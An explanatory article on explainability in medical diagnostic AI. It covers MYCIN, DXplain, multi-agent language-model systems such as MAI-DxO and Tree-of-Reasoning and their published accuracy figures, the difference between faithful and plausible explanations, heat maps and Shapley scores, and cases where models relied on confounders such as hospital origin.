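# Explainability in AI diagnosis: what clinicians can and cannot understand about multi-agent reasoning

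## What is a clinician meant to understand about a diagnostic AI?

In medical AI, explainability is the degree to which a person can find out why a diagnostic program gave its answer. These programs take in a patient's symptoms, test results or scans and return a diagnosis, or a ranked list of possible ones, for a clinician to consider. Research on them began in the 1960s, and by the 1970s some applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. Many current programs run on neural networks, which learn from examples. Some of the newest combine the outputs of several agents into one diagnosis. Each agent is a language model with its own role, instructions and sometimes tools. As these programs changed, it became harder to tell why they gave a particular answer.

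How much that matters depends on what the clinician needs to know, and "understanding the AI" can mean several quite different things.

### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (US National Academies, 2015) describes diagnosis as a loop in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis and go back for more information. Suppose a 58-year-old woman arrives at a hospital suddenly short of breath. Her doctor takes a history, examines her and draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings: pneumonia, heart failure or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). A clear chest X-ray makes pneumonia less likely, while a swollen calf and recent knee surgery make a clot more likely.

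When only one or two candidate diagnoses remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for all the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether a single disease is enough to explain the case. The committee considers this check especially important before a risky test or treatment. It asks clinicians to reduce their doubt enough to choose the next step well, not to eliminate it, and to tell the patient how much doubt remains.

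Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision. It can help at any stage of diagnosis, for example by adding a disease that nobody had listed or suggesting the next test. *DxDirector*, a 2026 paper on a diagnostic language model, cites a misdiagnosis rate of close to 20% in clinical practice, so there is room for such help. But a doctor who adopts the software's answer still has to check it against the patient, and needs enough information to do so.

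### From rules to language models

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the early 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. Its medical knowledge was several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the premises supported the conclusion. One rule was roughly this: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The program worked backwards from the question it had to settle, finding rules that could answer it and prompting the physician for any missing facts.

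*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which MYCIN asks whether the infection began in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program displays the rule above, listing three premises as already established and the fourth as open. A second WHY brings the explanation that the family matters because another rule uses it to identify the organism. HOW shows where a fact came from. When the physician asks how the program knows that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites the rule responsible. For the gram stain, it cites the physician's own answer to question 11.

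MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including why a rule had failed. It produced explanations by translating that record into English, so the physician read the same rule that the computer had executed.

The rules also had gaps, which Clancey describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* after trying to teach medical students from them. One rule forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under eight. The drug settles in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN did not record that reason, so a student who asked for it could only get the rule back. Clancey also found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct.

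*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians on what they wanted from computer consultation programs. They rated 15 demands from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important), and the ability to explain decisions scored highest, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, second from the bottom, but the item asked about perfection, so the low score doesn't show that accuracy mattered less to them. The sample also leaned toward physicians interested in computing, since 85 had signed up for a course on the subject and only 41% of the others approached returned the form. Explanations did not lead to clinical adoption. MYCIN never entered routine use, largely because a physician had to type every fact into a terminal. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 1987 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few if any programs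 had an active role as consultants to physicians.

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s, has lasted longer. It holds more than 2,680 disease profiles, linked to about 6,100 clinical findings. A doctor enters the patient's findings, receives a ranked list of diseases, and can click on any disease to see which findings support it and which further ones would strengthen the case. This design also makes some errors traceable. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025), DXplain failed to list the right disease in nine of 36 difficult cases, and the team traced some of those failures to particular entries. The profile of one blood disorder lacked a relevant protein finding, and in another case the program had counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against a torn aorta.

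A neural network has no stored rule that a doctor can look up or correct. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the examples, and what it has learned about a torn aorta is spread across those weights. Developers can add a separate method that estimates which parts of an image or which items in a record mattered, but these estimates have had problems of their own. A language model is a neural network that produces text. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how it computes a probability for each possible next word given the words before it, using weights learned from enormous amounts of text. If a doctor asks why it made a diagnosis, the model will write a reason, often a good one. But it generates the reason word by word, as it did the diagnosis, rather than translating a stored rule. Feldman and colleagues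 call language models "predominantly black boxes" for this reason, though they tested models from early 2024 and add that newer ones increasingly attach references to their answers.

### Four things to understand

A clinician who wants to understand a diagnostic system might be after any of the following:

1. what the answer is, and how certain;
2. which facts of this case support it;
3. what process produced it;
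4. where the system tends to fail.

If a program returns "pulmonary embolism, 80%" for the breathless woman, a doctor who reads only the alert on her phone knows only the diagnosis and its stated certainty. A colleague who has examined the patient but hasn't opened the program can name the swollen calf and the knee surgery, both good grounds for suspecting a clot. An engineer with a copy of the software's log, in which the hospital has masked the patient's data and the result, can tell which components ran and how the program combined their outputs. An auditor who has compared a year of the program's answers with the final diagnoses knows that it misses clots in people with chronic lung disease, though she has never seen this patient's record or the code.

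These kinds of knowledge come from different places, so one explanation on a screen cannot supply them all. The doctor needs the supporting facts for the check that the National Academies describe, and she can often find them in the record herself. The system's weak spots show up only over many cases with known outcomes. Those cases are also needed to check the 80%, which is informative only if about eight in ten such answers turn out to be right. MYCIN's process was unusually easy to inspect, yet a physician could not have learned from any number of WHY queries which infections it tended to get wrong.

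### Explanations, plausible and faithful

An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced an output. Interpretability and transparency describe the system itself. Interpretability is how well a person can follow the way a model gets from input to output, and transparency is how much its makers disclose about it, including its training data, code, logs and test results. Many writers use these two terms interchangeably, but they are worth distinguishing because a company can publish every weight of a neural network without making it any easier to follow.

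*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, distinguishes two qualities of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that determined the model's output.

It is easy to build an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Imagine one program that labels chest X-rays and a second trained on sentences radiologists wrote to justify their own readings. The first program outputs "pneumonia", and the second adds that there is a hazy area in the lower right lung. The sentence sounds like a radiologist's because of the second program's training, and it may even be true of the image, but it carries no information about what the first program responded to. The second program could have produced the same sentence if the first had responded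 to a label in the corner of the film. The 2020 paper uses this kind of text generator as an example, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

MYCIN, by contrast, shows that an explanation can be complete and faithful to how a program works but useless at the bedside. A physician might wonder why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids. A good clinician's order of questions usually reflects a line of thought, but MYCIN tried its rules by number, so its questions often followed the order in which someone had entered the rules. It asked about alcoholism first because that rule was number 535 and the rule on steroids was number 543.

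Developers have reasons to favour plausibility. In 1982, Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* listed four purposes of explanation: finding errors while building the program, assuring users that its reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them. Finding errors requires a faithful explanation, but a merely plausible one can assure and persuade users even when the advice is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. Language models make this more worrying. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* warns that their output can look fluent and convincing even when the underlying reasoning is incomplete or the details of the case do not support it.

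A claim is source-grounded if the reader can check it against the patient's record, an image or a cited document, without relying on the model. For example, a doctor can confirm in a minute that "the left calf measures three centimetres more than the right". She then knows that the diagnosis has some support, but not whether the calf measurement played any part in the model's answer.

### Trust, reliance and the explainability gap

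Describing what clinicians do with an explanation requires separating trust from reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, makes the usual distinction, describing trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. One can occur without the other. A junior doctor may think poorly of a program but follow it because the ward protocol requires it, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) classifies as "reliance without trust".

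Clinicians can rely too much on a diagnostic AI. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI in decision making, earlier research focused on getting people to follow AI advice as much as possible. Definitions of appropriate reliance still differ between authors, but the core idea is to follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Acceptance rates alone cannot measure this. For example, if a program is right in 90 of 100 cases, two doctors could each accept 90 of its answers but differ in how often they respond appropriately. A doctor who rejects only the ten wrong answers responds appropriately all 100 times, while one who rejects ten right answers and accepts all ten wrong ones does so 80 times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these concepts, therefore separates metrics for trust, reliance and appropriate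 reliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking. It does the most harm when the user cannot tell good advice from bad. Agreement can also increase the bias. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less. A doctor who already suspects a clot and reads "pulmonary embolism" on the screen has little motive to read the reasoning behind it.

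The explainability gap is the difference between what determined a system's answer and what its user can find out about it. A faithful explanation narrows the gap if the user can follow it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation doesn't narrow the gap but gives the user the impression that it has closed, which encourages automation bias. In a 2025 opinion piece for SIIM, a society for medical imaging informatics, Salehi, Erickson and Singh use "gap" more broadly, to mean the distance between what AI systems can do and what clinicians can understand about their reasoning. They argue that this gap is growing as groups of agents take over work that single models used to do, though they don't measure it. When several agents have contributed to a diagnosis, a doctor who asks why may need a separate explanation for each agent and another for the step that combined their outputs.

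## How does a multi-agent system reach a diagnosis?

In a multi-agent diagnostic system, a program sends each agent a role ("you are a radiologist") and some or all of the patient's data, and the agent returns text. After the first round, the agents "discuss" the case: the program copies text from other agents into each agent's input.

The agents in a system can all run on the same model. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses one model for all five of its roles (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). In *Tree-of-Reasoning*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) run all four of their agents on the model DeepSeek-V3. Within each system, the agents differ only in their instructions and the text they receive.

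### From the case file to the answer

A multi-agent system may receive the whole case at the start or gather it in pieces. Tree-of-Reasoning starts with a complete hospital record and divides it among four agents: an outpatient doctor, a laboratory doctor, a radiology doctor and a pathology doctor. The radiology agent reads a written report of the scan, not the scan itself. MAI-DxO starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to request everything else.

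The designers of both systems fixed the roles in advance, though other systems have a model pick specialists to suit the case. MAI-DxO divides the work by task, not by specialty. One role keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them. A devil's advocate points out evidence against the leading diagnosis. Of the remaining two roles, one vetoes expensive tests that would add little, and the other checks the panel's output for invalid test names and inconsistencies.

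In Tree-of-Reasoning, each agent then writes a first opinion from the point of view of its specialty. It can also use a search tool, which finds the three best-matching passages in sources such as medical textbooks, research abstracts and Wikipedia. The program adds these passages to the agent's input.

The discussion follows a fixed algorithm that Peng and colleagues set out. At each turn, the program checks whether each agent should respond to the diagnoses so far. If so, the agent chooses which other agents to address and writes an opinion for each. The program stores these opinions in a log, which every agent uses to revise its diagnosis at the end of the round. Peng and colleagues allowed at most two rounds of two turns each.

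The system then has to combine the agents' opinions into one answer. A program can count votes, which records how many agents disagreed with the majority but not why. Alternatively, a synthesizer can read all the opinions and write a single conclusion. This can preserve the agents' reasons, but the synthesizer's instructions and output determine which ones the reader sees.

A system also needs a rule for when to stop, which may be after a set number of rounds, when the agents agree, or when the leading diagnosis seems certain enough. MAI-DxO uses a certainty threshold. After each new finding, the role that keeps the ranked list is supposed to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds between two diseases by how much more likely the finding is with one than with the other. Suppose pneumonia starts out four times as likely as a pulmonary embolism, and a swollen calf is eight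 times as likely with an embolism as with pneumonia. If the patient has a swollen calf, the odds become two to one in favour of an embolism. But a language model plays this role and writes the probabilities itself, so the threshold is only as reliable as those numbers.

### Four designs

MedAgents, from 2024, has agents in doctors' roles discuss a question over several rounds until they settle on an answer. MDAgents, from the same year, adjusts the panel to the difficulty of the case. *The Agentic Shift* (2026), a student project at University College London, describes three tiers. A language model first rates the complexity of the query. A simple query goes to one agent, and a harder one goes to a few specialist agents whose reports a synthesizer combines. The hardest go to a larger panel that debates before a moderator agent writes the recommendation. If the model wrongly rates a difficult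 case as simple, only one agent assesses it, and a clinician who sees only the final answer may not be able to tell.

Peng and colleagues criticise both systems for returning a diagnosis with little explanation, and warn that key information can be lost over several rounds of discussion. They were promoting a rival design, so they had reason to look for faults. To address these problems, they make every agent write in the same three-level outline, which they call an evidence tree. Each diagnosis is at the top, with the reasoning for it underneath and the supporting findings at the bottom.

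One example tree lists tuberculosis as a possible diagnosis. The agent cites a chronic cough, recurrent fever and several abnormal areas in the lungs. It also lists a negative tuberculosis test as supporting evidence, with a comment that false negatives are possible. A doctor reading the tree can see that the agent discounted a test result that went against the diagnosis, and she can decide whether she would have done the same. But the layout has no separate place for evidence against a diagnosis, so she has to notice that the third item listed as evidence counts against tuberculosis.

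The interaction log records the agents' objections to one another. The published algorithm returns the final tree and the selected diagnoses, but not that log. If an agent objects in the first round and later concedes, the final tree may not show that it objected.

In each round, MAI-DxO's panel debates internally, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Any new results inform the next round. Nori and colleagues describe a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, pursued antibiotic toxicity, ordered $3,431 of tests, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO, using the same model, in its first round listed toxins available inside the hospital. It then asked about hand sanitizer and confirmed the diagnosis at a cost of $795.

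The researchers attribute such differences to the roles that track and challenge hypotheses. They base this on reading the agents' text from the runs, which assumes that the text shows what drove the agents' choices.

| System | What the agents share | What settles the answer | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgents | Their contributions over several rounds | Group discussion | A diagnosis with a short explanation, according to Peng and colleagues |
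| MDAgents | Nothing on simple cases; reports or a debate on harder ones | One agent, a synthesizer or a moderator, depending on the tier | Much the same, according to Peng and colleagues |
| MAI-DxO | The findings so far and the panel's debate | Panel consensus, once certainty passes a threshold | The questions, tests and results in order, plus the panel's text |
| Tree-of-Reasoning | Evidence trees and written opinions on them | A final step that merges the trees | The merged tree, with the discussion in a separate log |

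The last column describes what the software produces, which may be more than a clinician would see. The physicians in the 2025 MAI-DxO study worked on the cases themselves, as a comparison group. They did not read the panel's reasoning or use it to make a decision.

### What the accuracy figures compare

Microsoft has published two rounds of results for MAI-DxO. Both use 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which the journal selects because they are difficult and instructive. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the case file and releases a finding only when the system or physician requests it. If the file doesn't contain the requested finding, the gatekeeper generates one consistent with the rest of the case. Another model scores the final diagnosis against the published one, and its scores mostly matched those of physicians who graded a sample.

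For the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalist physicians with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the published cases are easy to find online. Their average diagnostic accuracy was 19.9%, and the best physician reached 41%.

The second study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Lapid reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that this time the doctors in the comparison group could use textbooks and the internet. The study also added 325 emergency cases from a hospital database. The main scores come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, and the score for GPT-5 alone comes from Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere,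 mint a háziorvosok* (2026).

| Cases | Underlying model | Model alone | With MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases (2025) | o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% | 19.9%, on 56 of the cases, without outside sources |
| 304 journal cases (2026) | GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 36.1%, with reference materials |
| 325 emergency cases (2026) | GPT-5 | Little different | 80.3% | 46.8%, with reference materials |

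The accuracy gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians is much larger than the gap between MAI-DxO and the model inside it. In 2025, adding the panel raised the model's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant gain. A more elaborate version, in which several panels worked separately and another chose among their answers, reached 85.5%, a significant gain. The standard version had a clearer effect on estimated costs, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy. Qubit reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46% to almost 69% on the journal cases in the 2026 study.

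The physicians' scores depended heavily on whether they could use reference materials. According to SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla*, doctors without them scored 22% in the new study, and the claim that the system was nearly four times as accurate applies only to this group. The system was a little more than twice as accurate as doctors who could look things up. Neither group included the specialists who would normally handle such cases. None of the journal's patients were healthy or had only a minor complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient does not have.

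The "model alone" column may also understate what a single model can do, because both studies gave it only a short, simple prompt. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.5 scored 72% on the journal cases with this kind of prompt, below the older GPT-5, but almost 87% with MAI-DxO. It is more likely that the short prompt failed to bring out the newer model's ability than that the model is worse at medicine. If so, some of MAI-DxO's benefit comes from better instructions and not from having several roles. Nori and colleagues similarly suggest that the panel may override habits that models acquire in general-purpose training. A fairer baseline would give one agent the same advice about tracking hypotheses, seeking contrary evidence and weighing costs, without any debate.

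On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference to newer models. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, according to Inc. Russia. These cases are closer to ordinary practice, but Libnanews' *Medizinische Diagnose* explains that they include only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and exclude those who went straight to resuscitation. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the 488 records in the full collection and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, differences of a few points between systems mean little.

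Single models have done well on emergency records too. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which one OpenAI reasoning model outperformed two experienced physicians overall. The model used the electronic records available at three points between triage and admission. Tools can also produce large gains without a panel. *The Agentic Shift* cites a cancer-care system with a single agent that could search guidelines and analyse images. It reached correct conclusions in about 90% of 20 cases, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 without tools.

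Tree-of-Reasoning reports a larger benefit from its agents. Peng and colleagues tested it on the records of 952 inpatients from 37 departments of a large public hospital. Since many patients had several diseases, they measured precision (the share of the system's diagnoses that were correct) and recall (the share of the patient's diagnoses that it found). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

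The system had a precision of 95.7% and a recall of 46.6%, meaning it missed more than half of the patients' recorded diagnoses. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 62.7%, compared with 46.6% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. Almost all the improvement came from recall. No physicians took the test, which was easier than open-ended diagnosis because the systems chose from a list that mixed the patient's real diseases with others drawn at random from the same department.

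Peng and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. F1 fell by 11.6 points when agents exchanged ordinary prose instead of using the tree format, and by 5.5 points when they no longer checked one another's work. On these records, organising the evidence mattered more than cross-checking. The team also ran MedAgents and MDAgents, which scored 49.2% and 47.0%. DeepSeek-V3, instructed to reason step by step, scored slightly higher than either, at 49.5%.

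### Research and clinical use

MAI-DxO is still a research system. All its published results come from past cases and simulated exchanges, and Microsoft has not said when or how it might sell the system, according to SMARTmania. Beth Israel Deaconess is to host the first test with patients. Those who consent will interact with the system alongside their usual care, and researchers will compare its advice with the doctors' decisions. Qubit describes this trial as under way, but Lapid and SMARTmania describe it as a future step. SMARTmania reports that Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health AI team, expects it to begin within months but gave no date. *Microsoft says its AI shows 'higher diagnostic accuracy' than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, expects major deployments in 2027.

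Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel tested AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, during real urgent-care visits while doctors watched the exchanges live, and published the results in *The Lancet* in October 2026. The study was supervised research, which is still some way from routine hospital use.

The other three designs also come from research papers. MedAgents and MDAgents mainly answer medical questions, and the results for Tree-of-Reasoning come from stored records. Such evidence is typical of the field. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical systems that plan, use tools or coordinate several agents, and found that most of the evidence came from public test sets, simulations, past records and small expert evaluations. Published studies don't fully show what hospitals use, since a company can install a system without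 publishing anything about it.

### An invented case, in full and in summary

In this invented case, a 61-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a two-day cough and a sharp pain on his right side when he breathes in. His temperature is 37.9 °C, his heart rate is 118 and his oxygen saturation is 90%. Blood tests show raised markers of inflammation and a raised level of D-dimer, a protein fragment that increases when the body breaks down clots but also during many infections. The X-ray report describes a small hazy patch at the base of the right lung. A nurse has noted that his left leg came out of a plaster cast four days ago.

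The hospital's system has a history agent, a laboratory agent and an imaging agent. Each receives its own part of the record, and after the first round the program passes each agent's opinion to the other two. After the second and last round, a synthesizer receives the final opinions, with instructions to report the majority diagnosis, the evidence for it and the next step.

| Stage | Full trace | What the clinician sees |
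|---|---|---|
| First opinions | Imaging: pneumonia, because of the hazy patch. Laboratory: pneumonia, because of the inflammation; infection could explain the D-dimer. History: pulmonary embolism, because of the recent cast, fast heart rate and low oxygen; order a CT scan of the lung arteries. | Nothing |
| Second round | Imaging: a clot can also cause a patch like this, but pneumonia is more common; no change. Laboratory: no change. History: the patch is too small to explain the low oxygen; still embolism, and still order the CT scan. | Nothing |
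| Count | Pneumonia 2, pulmonary embolism 1 | Nothing |
| Final answer | The three last opinions, the synthesizer's instructions and its summary | "Pneumonia, right lower lung. Supported by cough, raised temperature, raised inflammatory markers and a hazy patch on X-ray. Start antibiotics." |

The findings in the summary are all true and supported by their sources, so checking them against the record will probably make the doctor more confident that the patient has pneumonia. The record also mentions the plaster cast, but nothing on her screen gives her a reason to look for it. She also doesn't know that the imaging agent's output included a concession that a clot could cause the same patch, which weakens the most visible evidence for pneumonia.

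One agent twice requested a scan that could have settled the question, but the summary replaced that request with a prescription for antibiotics. If the man has a clot, the antibiotics will not treat it, and he may not get the anticoagulant he needs.

This can happen without a software fault, because the synthesizer followed its instructions, which did not ask for minority opinions. If the screen showed the 2–1 count, the doctor would at least know that the agents disagreed, though not why. If the synthesizer were told to list every diagnosis that an agent still supports, along with the test that would confirm or rule it out, the screen would show one more line: "Pulmonary embolism not excluded: recent leg cast, low oxygen; consider CT scan." Without that line, she would have to open the trace and read the history agent's entries, if the hospital's software lets her.

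## When was a medical model's reasoning misread, and what did its explanations show?

A multi-agent system produces a written trace that a doctor can read. Most earlier image and risk models return only a label or a probability, such as "pneumonia, 87%", so developers add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Researchers have tested such methods for about a decade, and have also found models that relied on a hospital's equipment or a surgeon's ink marks when users assumed the models were responding to disease.

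### Heat maps, feature scores and similar cases

A heat map colours the parts of an image that raised the model's score for a diagnosis. One of the most widely used methods is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass many small pattern detectors over an image. In the last convolutional layer, each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever its pattern appears. One map might respond to hazy texture and another to sharp bony edges, though nobody assigns them these meanings.

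GradCAM first calculates how much the score for pneumonia would change if each number in a feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. The average gradient across a map becomes that map's weight. The method then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets any negative total to zero:

weight of map k = average, over all cells, of (change in score ÷ change in the cell's value)

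heat in a cell = the larger of 0 and Σ (weight of map k × value of map k in that cell)

If the haze map has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 in one cell, and the bony-edge map has a weight of −0.2 and a value of 3 there, the heat in that cell is (0.5 × 4) + (−0.2 × 3) = 1.4. The program stretches the grid over the X-ray and colours it. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was only 14 cells by 14, so the smooth colours on the screen come from a rough measurement. The colours also show only a location. Heat over the lower right lung fits pneumonia, but a network that responded to a tube lying across the same spot could produce the same picture.

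For models that work from items in a patient's record, developers often use feature scores. Many of these are based on the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Imagine a model that predicts the risk of death for a patient with a serious infection. Its baseline prediction is 10%. Given only her lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, it predicts 25%. Given only her age, it predicts 15%, and given both it predicts 40%. The two facts together add 30 points, but each one's contribution depends on which the model receives first:

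| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 15 points (10% to 25%) | 15 points (25% to 40%) |
| Age, then lactate | 25 points (15% to 40%) | 5 points (10% to 15%) |
| Average, the Shapley value | 20 points | 10 points |

With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here S stands for each possible set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only those features. The scores add up to the difference between the baseline and the prediction. A record with 46 items has about 70 trillion possible combinations, so programs such as SHAP estimate the scores.

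The score "lactate: +20 points" describes how the model's prediction changes with the information it has, not what would happen to the patient after a treatment. A doctor who reads it might wrongly conclude that lowering the lactate would cut the patient's risk by 20 points. Lactate usually rises because something else is wrong, and a drug that lowered it without treating the infection might leave her just as likely to die. The score also doesn't show that lactate interacts with age, adding 15 points when the model doesn't know her age and 25 when it does. The scores depend on the baseline too. If the developers had taken it from intensive-care patients with an average risk of 30%, the same patient's scores would add up to 10 points instead of 30.

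A program can also retrieve similar cases. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the program finds the stored images whose lists are closest to the new image's list. A dermatologist might see five earlier moles with their confirmed diagnoses, four of them melanomas. She can judge for herself whether they resemble the new mole, which she cannot do with a Shapley score. But the program compares only the lists, which may partly reflect the lighting or the camera. Unless the model diagnoses by comparing cases, the retrieved ones did not determine its answer either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians and found that several linked explanations by example to better results, while the effect of heat maps and feature scores on decisions was less clear.

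### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The team also tried a less accurate program that learned if-then rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

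*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule described a real pattern in the data. Patients with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

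The team found the error because a person could read the rule, without any post-hoc explanation. They assumed, based on the rule-based model, that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. This is likely, since the networks had the same data. The team knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but gave up on the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team instead used logistic regression, a simpler statistical model that had made the same mistake about asthma but stored it as a single weight that they could change.

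Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 items of information on each. They used a model that adds up a separate graph for each item and a few graphs for pairs of items, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected this was because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Predicted risk was also lower when nobody had done a particular kidney blood test, presumably because doctors don't order it for patients who look well. A feature score for a laboratory test can therefore partly reflect a doctor's earlier judgement.

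The readable model was at least as accurate as the others. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a common method that is much harder to read. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

Caruana's 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, report that a later model of this kind also scored heart disease and an obstructed airway as protective. He points out that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, which needs to predict outcomes under existing care. A doctor deciding on treatment, however, needs to know what would happen if the care changed.

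Shapley scores would probably have exposed the asthma problem too. For a patient with asthma, a faithful list of scores would show asthma with a negative score, such as −3 points, which most doctors would find strange. They might not object to a small negative score for chest pain or heart disease among dozens of others. The explanations would be equally accurate, but noticing the error would depend on what the reader already knew about the disease.

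### Chest X-rays that identify the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. Reports from Mount Sinai indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of images, compared with about 1% in the other two collections. Mount Sinai's rate was higher partly because its patients were sicker and partly because its labelling counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

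A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on NIH's when the team tested them separately. The higher combined score seems to have come from telling the two hospitals apart. A trivial model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the combined images.

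The researchers tested this explanation by drawing groups of 20,000 patients in which the overall pneumonia rate stayed at 5% but the difference between the two hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the trained network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The network relied more on which hospital an image came from when that was a better predictor of pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise and the drop from 0.732 to 0.641 may partly be chance. But the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 was statistically significant, while the network trained on equal rates showed no significant gap.

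To test whether an X-ray reveals its origin, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps for this network were brightest at the corners, and on some images they highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. These maps explain only the hospital network, so they don't establish that the pneumonia network used the token. The token wasn't necessary for identifying the hospital either, since on average 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with 95% certainty.

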